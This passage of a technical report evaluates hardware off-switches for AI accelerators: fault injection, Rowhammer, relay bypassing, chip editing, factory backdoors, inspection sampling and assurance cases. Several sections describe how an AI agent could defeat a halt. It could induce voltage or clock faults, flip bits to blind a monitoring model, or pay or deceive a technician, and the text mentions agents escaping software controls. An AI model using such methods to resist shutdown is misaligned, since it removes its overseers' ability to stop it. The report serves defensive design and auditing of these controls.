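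The original Xbox One lasted much longer. Microsoft launched the console in 2013, and its engineers were still calling it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced" seven years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026). Its security rests on a small start-up program built permanently into the silicon. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes a program meant to withstand "multiple targeted glitches from a persistent physical attacker". Its defences included random delays and repeated checks.

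In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to take control of the Xbox One with two voltage faults during one start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the chance of each fault succeeding at about 1%, so both succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. A machine can make those attempts unattended, and if each took ten seconds, 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

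Microsoft can't patch the program because it is part of the chip. The attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later One S or One X, and requires several hardware modifications, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026).

Twelve years is probably longer than an AI accelerator stays worth using, so a halt that went unbroken for that long would be a success. But an attacker might spend far more to unlock AI chips than anyone would spend to unlock a games console. The cost per machine also falls after someone finds a method. Gaasedelen needed millions of attempts to find the right conditions, but others can start from the published result, and Tom's Hardware expects that a small add-on circuit could automate the attack. For a halt meant to control 10,000 chips, the designer should estimate the cost of unlocking the ten-thousandth chip as well as the first.

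### Faults that software can cause

Software alone can sometimes cause hardware faults, so an AI agent may not need physical access to the chip. Processors change their voltage and clock speed to save energy, and privileged software can often control both. *CLKscrew* (2017) used these controls to attack ordinary Android devices. Malicious code in the kernel extracted secret keys from TrustZone, an area of an Arm processor that is supposed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the kernel. It also made TrustZone accept code the attackers had signed themselves.

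In *Plundervolt*, Gruss and Murdock lowered the voltage of Intel processors to cause errors inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the computer's software. They used the errors to recover cryptographic keys and to create memory faults in programs that had no bugs.

Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz (2022) explain in *Minefield* that these attacks work because privileged software sets the voltage for everything the processor runs, including the protected parts. Intel disabled the voltage control that made the attacks possible, which also stopped honest owners from using it to save energy.

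An attacker can also induce faults in ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory over and over until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to change those bits, so even a kernel with a proof of integrity can't prevent the attack by checking permissions. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to the memory of an Nvidia GPU.

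Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, warn that an attacker in a cloud data centre could flip bits from another customer's virtual machine on the same hardware. Very few flips may be enough to make a model useless. In one experiment they cite, flipping 13 of an image-recognition model's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. If a halt relies on an AI model to detect misbehaviour, and that model shares memory with the agent it watches, the agent might be able to corrupt the model so that it misses the misbehaviour.

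Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair random errors, but an attacker may be able to flip more bits than it can correct. Rahaman and colleagues instead propose circuits that detect unusual activity inside the model. These caught between 74% and 95% of attacks on language models and added less than 4% to the chip's area. They would be useful as an extra warning, but shouldn't be the only detector because they might miss a quarter of attacks.

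A claim that a halt works against "any software" therefore has to cover the faults software can cause. Halt logic that shares a power supply with the accelerator is at risk if an agent can send commands to the voltage regulator, and halt logic that shares a clock is at risk if the agent can raise the clock speed. A halt that keeps its settings in ordinary memory is exposed to Rowhammer, even if no program has permission to write to them.

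The simplest solution is to give the halt its own fixed supply and its own clock, and to store its state in latches instead of ordinary memory. If the halt must share a supply, the designer can give its circuits more spare time in each clock cycle than the accelerator's cores have. A falling voltage should then crash the cores before it affects the halt. The hardwired relay behind the server's red button avoids the problem as long as its coil has a separate supply that software can't adjust.

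### Do thousands of blocks reverse the advantage?

An attacker usually has to succeed only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that security blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker has to get past every one of them.

Suppose an attack defeats any one block with probability p, and the blocks are independent. The chance of defeating all N blocks is then pᴺ. But if there is also a probability c that the blocks share a flaw that lets the attack defeat them all at once, the chance becomes **c + (1 − c)pᴺ**, which is never less than c. The table uses a very strong attack that defeats a single block 90% of the time.

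| Number of blocks | Chance of defeating them all if they are independent | The same with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1% |

If the blocks are independent, the claim holds by a very wide margin. But if there is a 1% chance that they share a flaw, going from 100 blocks to 1,000 adds almost no protection. Every chip of the same design would also have the flaw, so an authority trying to control 10,000 of them would face a 1% chance of losing control of them all, rather than the loss of about 100.

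Nobody knows the true value of c. An attacker looking for a shared flaw would probably start with the supply voltage, the clock and the layout that the designer has copied thousands of times. Petrie also expects that several blocks might share a charge pump, the circuit that produces the high voltage needed to write to antifuses.

An attacker could also target the signal that sets every block's allowance to zero at power-on. Suppressing it might leave the counters with random starting values. A day's allowance needs a counter of about 47 bits, and a random value in a counter of that size would allow an average of about 14 hours of work without a licence. Each block should therefore generate its own reset signal and treat an implausible starting value as zero.

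Petrie's different kinds of block would help more than extra copies. If a chip had three kinds, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, and an attacker had to defeat all three, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. That calculation again assumes independence, and three kinds of block that share a power supply aren't fully independent.

The argument also depends on how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority is enough. If a fault has a 60% chance of defeating each of 10,000 independent blocks, it will defeat about 6,000. That is almost certain to give the attacker a majority, but there is no realistic chance of defeating all 10,000. The designer therefore has to arrange the blocks so that a few locked ones ruin the whole computation and no program can work around them.

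An attacker also may not have to defeat every block in one attempt. Once a fault tricks a block into accepting a false licence, the block keeps its allowance while the chip sits idle, so the attacker can carry on with the others. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of defeating any given block, about 950 attempts would give an even chance of unlocking all 10,000. The formula pᴺ would put the chance at 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ because it assumes that a single attempt must defeat every block.

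Petrie suggests a glitch detector in each block, which would prevent this by setting the allowance back to zero. The paper presents the detector as optional, but without it the blocks may offer little protection against a patient attacker. A fault that crashes the whole chip and makes it restart would also erase the attacker's progress.

The risk of damaging the chip deters attackers from cutting a circuit, but an induced fault lasts only a moment. An attacker can inject it while the blocks are checking licences and the chip has no other work to do. Afterwards the chip runs normally, as the Xbox One does after such a fault.

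Petrie's other main defence is to make each block check its licence at a different, random time, so that one voltage dip can't disrupt every check. Attackers got past random delays on the RP2350 and the Xbox One, but they needed only one or two well-timed faults. Timing thousands of faults would probably be much harder, provided each block chooses its own delay.

### Making a fault less useful

Designers can't prevent every fault, but they can make most faults lead to a stop. If a single bit means "run", one flip is enough to start the cores. If "run" is one particular pattern of 32 bits, a random pattern has only about a one in four billion chance of matching it. The final gate has to check the whole pattern itself, because otherwise an attacker can flip the single bit that reports the result of a separate check.

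OpenTitan also recommends spacing out the bit patterns for a controller's states, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one valid state into another. In the six-bit example, every pair of valid states can differ in at least four places, so changing Halted into Running takes at least four flips at once. An attacker who aims a laser at the wire carrying the final "enable" signal would still need only one fault, so it is worth having a second halt circuit elsewhere on the chip.

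Muench's attack shows the value of repeating a check immediately before the action it protects. Hextree's double fault shows that an attacker can still disturb both checks. Different circuits that check at unpredictable times are harder to defeat than one check performed twice.

Detectors should cover every power supply and clock speed, and there should be enough of them to sense local pulses. The chip's response to a detection matters just as much. The RP2350 restarts, and the attacker can try again. If every failed attempt triggered a detector and forced the attacker to wait a minute, the 625,000 attempts in IOActive's test would take more than a year instead of six hours. The chip would have to keep a record of the wait after losing power, or the attacker could skip it by switching the chip off and on.

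A harsher response is to disable the chip permanently after, say, 100 detections. An attacker with a 1 in 625,000 chance of success per attempt would then have about a 1 in 6,250 chance per chip. But a faulty power supply or a saboteur with a few minutes' access could also destroy honest customers' chips. For an AI server, a halt that stays on until someone turns a key is usually a better compromise.

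A mechanical relay's slowness helps protect it against induced faults. Its contacts take milliseconds to move, so a disturbance lasting a few nanoseconds can't close them. A button that stays down once pressed has no stored bit to flip. An attacker with the server on a workbench wouldn't need to induce a fault, though, because they could bypass the relay by connecting its contacts with a piece of wire.

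## Tampering with the chip, the board and the supply chain

A technician with hand tools could open a server and bridge its relay's contacts in about half an hour. At eight accelerators per server, 10,000 accelerators fill 1,250 servers, so four technicians could bypass every relay in about a month. They wouldn't need a password or any knowledge of how the chips work.

A halt meant to work against the server's owner has to be somewhere the owner can't easily reach. The table goes from the outside of the server inwards and ends with changes at the factory. The hours in it are illustrative.

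| Attack | Access | Skill and equipment | Effort for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging a relay on the board | The inside of the server | A technician with hand tools | About 625 hours of work |
| Moving the chips to a new board | The chips, and a supply of new boards | An electronics assembly line | Routine factory work once the new board exists |
| Opening the package | The chip, without its heat sink | A laboratory and some practice | Some chips break, and the rest still need a further attack |
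| Editing the circuits | Bare silicon, and a map of the circuits | Specialists with a focused ion beam | About 200,000 instrument hours, at 20 hours per chip |
| Changing the design or manufacture | The design files or the production line | A chip designer's knowledge | One change can reach every chip |

### Bypassing a halt on the board

An owner who moves the accelerators to a new board leaves the old board's relays, controllers and security chips behind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Those cards had no halt to remove, but rebuilding them involves much the same work as moving an accelerator to a new board.

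One defence is to pair the components, so that each checks the identity of the others and does not work in a new combination. The sealed enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed also needs pairing, because its secure processor is a separate chip. Someone who intercepted the accelerators before assembly could otherwise run them without that processor. But pairing only works if the accelerator contains a circuit that can stop it from running, and an attacker can then attack that circuit.

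There is also an argument for keeping safeguards off the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that can't be repaired without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. It suggests using separate hardware to check what AI chips do, which engineers could design for security alone. That makes sense where inspectors or guards can watch the connection between the two. But if the chip is in an unmonitored warehouse, separate hardware is the easiest part of a halt mechanism to remove.

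### Opening the package and editing the circuits

A data-centre accelerator usually has stacks of memory beside the main chip, on a shared base with very fine connections. An attacker can remove the heat sink and grind or etch away material to reach the silicon, but may break something in the process. Opening the package gives access for a laser, a focused ion beam or instruments that read stored secrets, but doesn't defeat a halt by itself.

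Chip companies use focused ion beams to repair prototypes. The beam can cut a wire inside a finished chip and, with the right gases, lay down a new one, so engineers can test a correction before paying for a new production run. An attacker could use the same method to disconnect the halt from the circuit it controls.

Attackers first have to find the right wire. On a leading-edge chip it may be only tens of nanometres wide, among billions of others and beneath many layers of metal. Finding it could take a team months of work on sample chips, or much less time with stolen design files. They have to find it only once for each design, but they have to edit every chip separately.

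At the hourly rates Keysight reported for the RP2350 work, editing 10,000 chips for 20 hours each would cost $80 million to $120 million and keep 23 instruments running day and night for a year. An accelerator's finer circuits would probably need a better and more expensive instrument.

Putting the halt on the same piece of silicon as the cores makes it much harder to bypass, but an attacker may still need only one edit if the halt has a single output wire. If each chip needed 1,000 edits at an hour each, the same job would take more than 1,100 instruments a year. This is the best argument for spreading a halt across the chip, as Petrie's security blocks do, provided that editing one shared wire can't defeat them all.

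It is unclear whether these attacks are getting easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that focused ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, but that chips are gaining smaller features and more metal layers. A chip's design is fixed once it is made, though, so it gets easier to attack as instruments improve. The workshop report suggests that replacing accelerators every few years limits this problem, if each new generation fixes the known weaknesses of the last.

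### Evidence, response and self-disablement

The same report defines four terms that product descriptions often mix up:

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware costs more to attack than some attackers can afford, but not all.
- **Tamper-evident** hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it.
- **Tamper-respondent** hardware acts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.
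- **Tamper-proof** hardware is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker.

Even "tamper-proof" is relative here, because somebody has to decide which attackers are relevant.

CNAS (2024) considered tamper-evident chips a fairly feasible next step. But evidence of tampering doesn't stop a machine on its own, so a hardware halt has to respond to the attack itself.

Banks already use tamper-respondent computers, called hardware security modules, to protect their cryptographic keys. The US government certifies these modules under the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. At level 3, the module must also erase its unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover. At level 4, it needs an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. IBM and Private Machines were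 selling level 4 modules in 2024, according to Petrie and colleagues.

In a typical enclosure, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or disturbs the conductor changes the measurement, which causes the module to erase its keys. Other designs fill the enclosure with radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect.

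Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that if an 820-square-millimetre chip sends 700 watts straight through two centimetres of copper, one side will be about 42°C hotter than the other. At 1,400 watts, the difference would be about 85°C, so even with the outer surface liquid-cooled to 30°C, the chip would be at about 115°C, which is too hot. A thinner copper wall would help, as would a sealed cooling loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

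The designer also has to decide how many accelerators to put in each enclosure. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around one chip. But accelerators often fail and need replacing, and an attacker who gets through one wall gains access to everything inside.

Protecting a secret is easier than enforcing a halt, because a security module can simply erase the secret. An attacker who steals an accelerator wants its computing power, which would remain if the enclosure only erased keys. The enclosure must therefore make the chip unable to compute.

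The chip could need a secret key to start, which the enclosure would delete if its sensors detected an attack. Petrie and colleagues favour putting thousands or millions of one-time-programmable bits throughout the chip, such as in its multiplication circuits. In an attack, nearby capacitors would supply the energy to write the bits, permanently disabling the circuits. They leave open whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair antifuses, a type of one-time-programmable bit. They also consider destroying the chip with heat, but warn that this could complicate manufacturing and create safety hazards.

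### When the sensors lose power

If the sensors run on the server's power supply, an attacker can unplug the server, wait for any stored energy to drain and open the enclosure without triggering them. Petrie and colleagues propose adding a battery so that the sensors also work during shipping and storage. Losing battery power would trigger the tamper response too, making the design fail-safe.

The response is permanent, however, so 1,000 spare accelerators left in a warehouse until their batteries ran down would all become useless. False alarms would also ruin working accelerators. If one enclosure in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a company with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 annually. A saboteur who found a way to set off the sensors remotely could ruin every accelerator in a data centre, so Petrie and colleagues make resistance to such attacks a design requirement.

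Some enclosures can protect a secret without a battery. Tiny variations in manufacturing make every enclosure electrically unique, and a circuit can measure these variations to calculate a key instead of storing one. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change, and the circuit calculates the wrong key at the next start. A chip that needed the right key to start would then stay off. Once the chip is running, sensors have to detect intrusion in the usual way, because the chip has already used the key.

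As with glitch detectors, a reversible stop may be enough for mild warnings, such as an unusual temperature. Only a cut in the enclosure would then disable the accelerator for good.

### Standards for state attackers

FIPS 140-3 certification is good evidence that a module withstands skilled attackers, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) that nation-states were not explicitly in scope when the standard was designed. Drawing on interviews and a workshop with security experts, they call for stricter specifications for resisting physical, electromagnetic and power-analysis attacks. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures, or how much that would cost per device.

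Gekker and colleagues want these protections for a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system and accept only a few kinds of request. The module would help halt a particular model, because erasing the key to its weights would make that copy unusable. A thief could still run another model on the hardware unless the device also disabled itself.

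The agenda estimates that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the complete module is several years away from production. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2023 book chapter for the 18-month to four-year range, which matches the January 2024 estimate from CNAS. Ansari adds that the same estimate allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread, making five and a half to eight years in all. The range hasn't shrunk in two and a half years, so it is best understood as how long the work would take once somebody funds it, rather than as a forecast of when the modules will arrive.

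### Strong links and weak links

The most developed attempt at a fail-safe physical lock is in US nuclear weapons. Their designers had to make sure a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike could not set off a nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories developed the approach in the 1970s and has published its principles, though the detailed designs are secret.

The parts of a nuclear weapon that can start a detonation sit inside an exclusion region, whose barrier keeps out stray electrical energy. Energy for a deliberate detonation must pass through strong links, rugged switches that stay open unless they receive a particular long pattern of signals. An accident is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern. Weapons generally have two different strong links. One responds to a signal that represents a human decision, and the other to a signal that the weapon produces only after it detects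 the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile.

No barrier survives unlimited heat, so the designers also include weak links. A weak link is a part the weapon cannot detonate without, and it fails permanently under less stress than the strong links can withstand. In a fire, the weak link should therefore fail while the strong links are still keeping energy out. The US requires the chance of an accident causing a nuclear detonation to be less than one in a million.

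A chip designer can borrow the idea of making the order of failure predictable. Rising heat or a falling voltage should stop the cores before it affects the halt. For example, the designer could make the clock that drives the cores fail at a lower temperature than the halt circuit. The exclusion region is also a useful model, because the designer has to account for every path by which energy can enter it.

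The strong and weak links in nuclear weapons mainly protect against accidents. The pattern that closes a strong link has to be hard to produce by chance, but not necessarily hard for a thief to discover. To prevent unauthorised use, the United States relies on separate coded locks, armed guards and close control of each weapon. Nobody can guard millions of commercial chips this way, especially when the owner is the adversary.

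A weapon stays off for decades and needs an unusual burst of energy to work once. An accelerator instead runs for years on ordinary electricity, which anyone can supply, while large amounts of heat and data cross its boundary. A weak link in an accelerator would have to survive years of heavy use and still fail reliably under attack.

### A backdoor from the factory

Most companies that design advanced chips pay another company to manufacture them. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files, could weaken the halt before the owner receives the chip.

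In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues showed how small a malicious change to a chip can be. They added a backdoor to the finished layout of an open-source processor and had the chip made. The backdoor takes a little electric charge from a nearby wire whenever the wire's signal changes. In normal use the signal changes rarely and the charge leaks away. An attacker's program can make the signal change so often that the charge builds up and changes the bit that gives a program supervisor privileges.

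The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. A varied set of ordinary test programs didn't trigger it. The backdoor took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, and its simplest version needed one extra gate, compared with 91 for a version built from ordinary digital logic.

The same kind of circuit could change a halt controller's state from Halted to Running, or hold the final "enable" wire on. A model checker wouldn't find the circuit, because the attacker adds it to the layout after the engineers have finished their proofs.

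Designers can try to leave no room on the chip for malicious circuits. Ordinary layouts use only about 60% to 70% of their area for logic, and Yang and colleagues still found space in one that used 80%. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting backdoors like A2 from within the chip, but a dishonest factory would also make the detector and could tamper with it.

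### What imaging can find

An inspector can compare a finished chip with its design by removing layers of material and photographing the circuits with an electron microscope. This usually destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined images from a 2023 study in which one team altered four chip designs and another looked for the changes. The second team missed some changes on the chip with the smallest features. The paper's improved method found every planted change on all four chips.

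Dorschel and colleagues then asked what a cleverer attacker would have changed. Designers build chips from libraries of standard cells that each perform a simple function. In all four libraries, the researchers found cells that do different things but look almost identical in the images. Most of these have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. By swapping such cells in an open-source processor, they designed a backdoor that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

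A halt could be vulnerable to such a swap. The cell that supplies a constant 0 can look like the one that supplies a constant 1, and a constant may be all that keeps a factory override switched off. The designer can defend against this by telling the synthesis software not to use the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues found that this added negligible overhead. More sensitive imaging might also distinguish some of these cells, but it would be slow and expensive across a whole chip. The tests went no smaller than a 28-nanometre process, which is several generations older than those used for current AI chips.

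### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction p of the chips have been altered, and an inspector who images an altered chip recognises the change with probability d. If the inspector images n chips chosen at random from a much larger batch, the chance of missing every alteration is (1 − pd)ⁿ. With 1% of chips altered, 300 samples and perfect imaging (d = 1), that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

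| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 samples miss them all, perfect imaging | The same if imaging recognises half of altered chips | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one, perfect imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | Less than one in a million | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 86% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 98.5% | 29,956 |

Sampling works well against an attacker who needs many altered chips, but not against one who needs only a few. If an attacker altered 100 chips out of a million to run unrestricted, an inspection of 300 would almost certainly miss them all. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, that inspection would also destroy $9 million of hardware. Inspecting bare chips before assembly would cost less, but it would miss any changes made later. The inspector has to choose the samples, because a dishonest supplier would hand over unaltered ones.

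If the factory alters the pattern it uses to make every chip, p is 100%, and one sample is enough as long as imaging can recognise the change. If imaging can't recognise it, d is zero, and the inspector would find nothing even after destroying the whole batch. More samples therefore help against selective tampering, while better images and a safer cell library help against a change to the whole production run.

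*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chip manufacture well enough, and recommends the strongest combination of checks for the most critical chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest buying secure processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs, so that one dishonest factory can't control the result.

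A halt is small enough to put on a separate chip with large, old-fashioned features, which inspectors can examine more easily. Those features are also easier for an owner to edit, and a separate chip is easier to bypass. This might be acceptable to a buyer who mainly distrusts the factory, especially if the halt will stay in a guarded data centre. A regulator who mainly distrusts the owner would do better to put the halt inside the accelerator, although it would be harder to inspect there.

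## Testing an installed halt path and judging a claim about it

A well-designed halt can still fail if someone installs it incorrectly. An electrician might connect one power cable on the wrong side of the relay, so that the server's red button stops seven accelerators and leaves the eighth running. Checking the design wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the drawing is correct. Somebody has to press the button and measure whether all eight accelerators stop.

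### The acceptance test

An acceptance test takes place before the server does any real work and covers everything from the trigger to the actual stop. The testers should measure the supply voltage at each of the eight accelerators and stop timing when the last one no longer has enough voltage to compute. A warning light or log entry might show only that a signal arrived somewhere, as the MacBook's camera light did.

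The test needs to include full load, because the relay then has to interrupt the largest current, and an arc between its contacts can weld them together. But a lightly loaded server may take longer to stop. If the relay is upstream of the server's power supply, the supply's capacitors keep the accelerators running briefly after the relay opens. Capacitors that last 15 milliseconds at full load would last about 150 milliseconds at a tenth of that load.

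The table gives a test for the invented server, assuming it has two relay channels, as in the failure calculation.

| Test | Passes if | Fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button at full load, then when nearly idle | All eight accelerators lose power within one second | A second power feed, welded contacts or slow capacitors |
| Hold one relay closed and press the button, then repeat with the other | The server stops both times | A dead relay hidden by a working one |
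| Disconnect each wire from the button in turn | The server stops | Wiring that needs a signal in order to stop |
| After a stop, release the button, switch the rack off and on, and send every restart command | The accelerators stay off until someone turns the key | A latch that clears itself |
| Give an engineer every administrator's password and repeat the tests while the engineer tries to keep the server running | The results don't change | A setting that lets software affect the halt |

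Repeating the test finds intermittent faults, but it can't establish how reliable the halt is. After n presses without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 presses. Confirming the calculated figure for two relays, one failure in 45,000 emergencies, would take about 135,000 presses without a failure, and that many presses would probably wear the relays out.

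The test should also include the people who are supposed to press the button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a subway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than twenty minutes. Some were willing to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did, and the man died ten days later. The hazard was obvious, and nobody needed permission to press the button. An operator who suspects that an AI agent is misbehaving has a much harder decision, possibly while a manager worries about the cost of stopping.

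Drills can help test an installed halt path. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers set clear procedures for escalating an emergency and practise them regularly. A realistic drill would start with an ambiguous warning in the middle of the night and measure the time until the accelerators lose power. If that takes 40 minutes because staff are deciding whether to act, a faster relay won't help.

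### Proof tests, overrides and resets

The failure formulas give the interval between proof tests. Each test interrupts the server, so the least disruptive time to run one is at a planned shutdown, after the software has saved its work. Technicians should test the halt before they clean or repair anything, or they may fix a fault without learning it was there.

The results also show whether the assumed failure rate was right. In a data centre with 10,000 of these servers, each year's tests should find about 17 or 18 dead relay channels. If they find 50, the real rate is about three times the assumed one, and the owner should recalculate the halt's reliability.

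Technicians sometimes need to disable a halt while the server keeps running, for example to replace a worn button. Engineers call this a maintenance override. If overrides total eight hours a year, the halt is unavailable for 0.09% of the time, which is about 40 times the calculated failure probability of the two relays. Stopping the server during the work avoids the problem.

If the owner does allow overrides, each one needs an entry in a log that records:

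- the server, and the reason for the override
- who asked for it and who approved it
- when it started and when it must end
- who tested the halt afterwards, and the result

The agents running in the data centre shouldn't be able to read or change this log. A paper log would be enough. It also helps to use a lock that holds the key while the override is on, because the key's empty hook in the control room then shows that a halt is disabled somewhere.

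The person who holds the reset key should not be responsible for finishing the job that the halt interrupted, and should have to record why the server stopped before restarting it. Perez gives an example of a careful restart on a much larger scale. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Perez finds that laws about stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarts.

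### Attack tests that a buyer can use

The owner's engineers will mostly test for faults they have thought of, so outsiders should also attack the halt. A buyer learns very little from a claim that a product "passed independent testing", so a useful report states which version the outsiders attacked, what access and documents they had, how long they worked, what they spent and what they found. Raspberry Pi's account of the RP2350 attacks is a good model because it also describes the company's mistaken assumptions.

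Outsiders may also hesitate to embarrass a customer. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). A panel advising the state suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. A buyer can reduce this pressure too by paying for the attack test and agreeing in advance that the testers may publish the results, with a delay if the vendor needs time to fix a flaw.

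### An assurance case

An assurance case brings all this evidence together. It consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, the evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions that would void the claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case, and RAND recommends that AI developers build validated ones.

A bad assurance case can be worse than none. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An assurance case should therefore make it easy for a sceptical reader to find the step most likely to be wrong.

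The table takes the earlier claim about the invented server and adds the evidence for each part and the conditions that would void it.

| Part of the claim | What it covers | Evidence | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | The eight accelerators in this server. Other servers and other copies of the model keep running. | An inspector traces every power cable, and testers measure the voltage at each accelerator. | Anyone changes a card, cable or power supply and doesn't repeat the test. |
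| Within what time | One second from the press of the button | The slowest result of 30 tests, at full and light load | A new power supply stores more energy. |
| Against whom | Any software, including an AI agent with every password. No claim against a person at the rack. | The wiring diagram shows no programmable part between the button and the relays, and an attack test finds no way round. | A new version of the board connects the halt to a controller. |
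| For how long | Until a person turns the key | The restart tests | Someone leaves the key in the lock. |
| Assuming what | The accelerators have no second feed, at least one relay opens, nobody has altered the wiring, and losing the accelerators endangers nobody. | Inspections, yearly proof tests, seals on the case, and a review of what the model controls | A test is overdue, a seal is broken, an override is on, or the model starts controlling physical equipment. |

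All the accelerators' power goes through both relays, and pressing the button cuts the current that holds each relay closed. No programmable part can restore that current, so the accelerators stop unless both relays stick closed, which is very unlikely according to the failure calculation.

The least reliable assumption is that the wiring has not changed since the test. Suppose technicians repair each server twice a year, and one repair in 1,000 accidentally defeats the halt, perhaps because someone adds a power cable. With yearly tests, such a mistake would last six months on average, so about one server in 1,000 would have a useless halt at any time. That is about 45 times the chance that both relays stick. Pressing the button after every repair would find nearly all these mistakes.

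Testing the halt wouldn't stop a technician from deliberately defeating it afterward, perhaps because an agent has paid or deceived them. Seals and a rule that two people must be present make this harder. A breaker further upstream, in a room the technician can't enter, would still cut the power.

### Four designs compared

The next table gives a verdict on each design against Ansari's three tiers, in which the attacker has the chip, and against an attacker who runs hostile software without physical access.

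| Design | Hostile software | Tier 1: firms avoiding rules | Tier 2: well-resourced groups | Tier 3: states | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy | Weak. Agents escaped software controls in 2026. | Fails. The owner controls the operating system. | Fails for the same reason. | Fails for the same reason. | In wide use |
| Separate-processor check | Fairly strong if the agent can't reach the update system. The evidence is mostly the maker's description, and the Triton attack is a warning. | Fails if the firm administers the processor, which follows from the design. | Fails. The attacker can remove the processor or reroute its connections. | Fails in the same way. | New in 2026 |
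| Hardwired board cut | Strong. The wiring supports the claim, as does long experience in factories. | Fails. A technician could bridge the relay in about half an hour, by estimate. | Fails in the same way. | Fails in the same way. | Mature parts, but an invented server |
| Authorisation built into the chip | Strong on paper, unless the agent can get licences from the authoriser. Nobody has tested a chip. | Strong on paper if it is in the circuits, weaker in firmware. | Doubtful. Fault attacks defeated the RP2350 and the Xbox One. | Weak. A state could edit a few chips, or add a backdoor like A2 at the factory. | A design, with no chip yet |

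The hardwired cut would best suit an AI company that mainly fears its own agents and keeps its servers in a guarded building. The cut doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the company. For that regulator, only authorisation built into the chip is promising, and it has the least evidence behind it. None of the evidence for tiers 2 and 3 comes from an attack on a halt in an AI accelerator, so the verdicts on those tiers could change in either direction.

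### Questions for a vendor

Vendors rarely publish an assurance case, so a buyer often has to start from an advertisement. Some common phrases in these advertisements leave out what the buyer most needs to know.

| Phrase | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| "Hardware-enforced" | Which part decides to stop, and can anyone update its firmware or settings? |
| "In silicon" | Did the factory fix the rule in the circuits, or does software load it, as with Nvidia's Sentry? |
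| "Cannot be overridden" | By whom? What do your own technicians do when they need to work on it? |
| "Isolated" or "out-of-band" | Which accounts can reprogram the isolated part, and do any of them also control the host? |
| "Stops in milliseconds" | From which event to which event, and at what load? |
| "Tamper-proof" | Against an attacker with what equipment, budget and time? |
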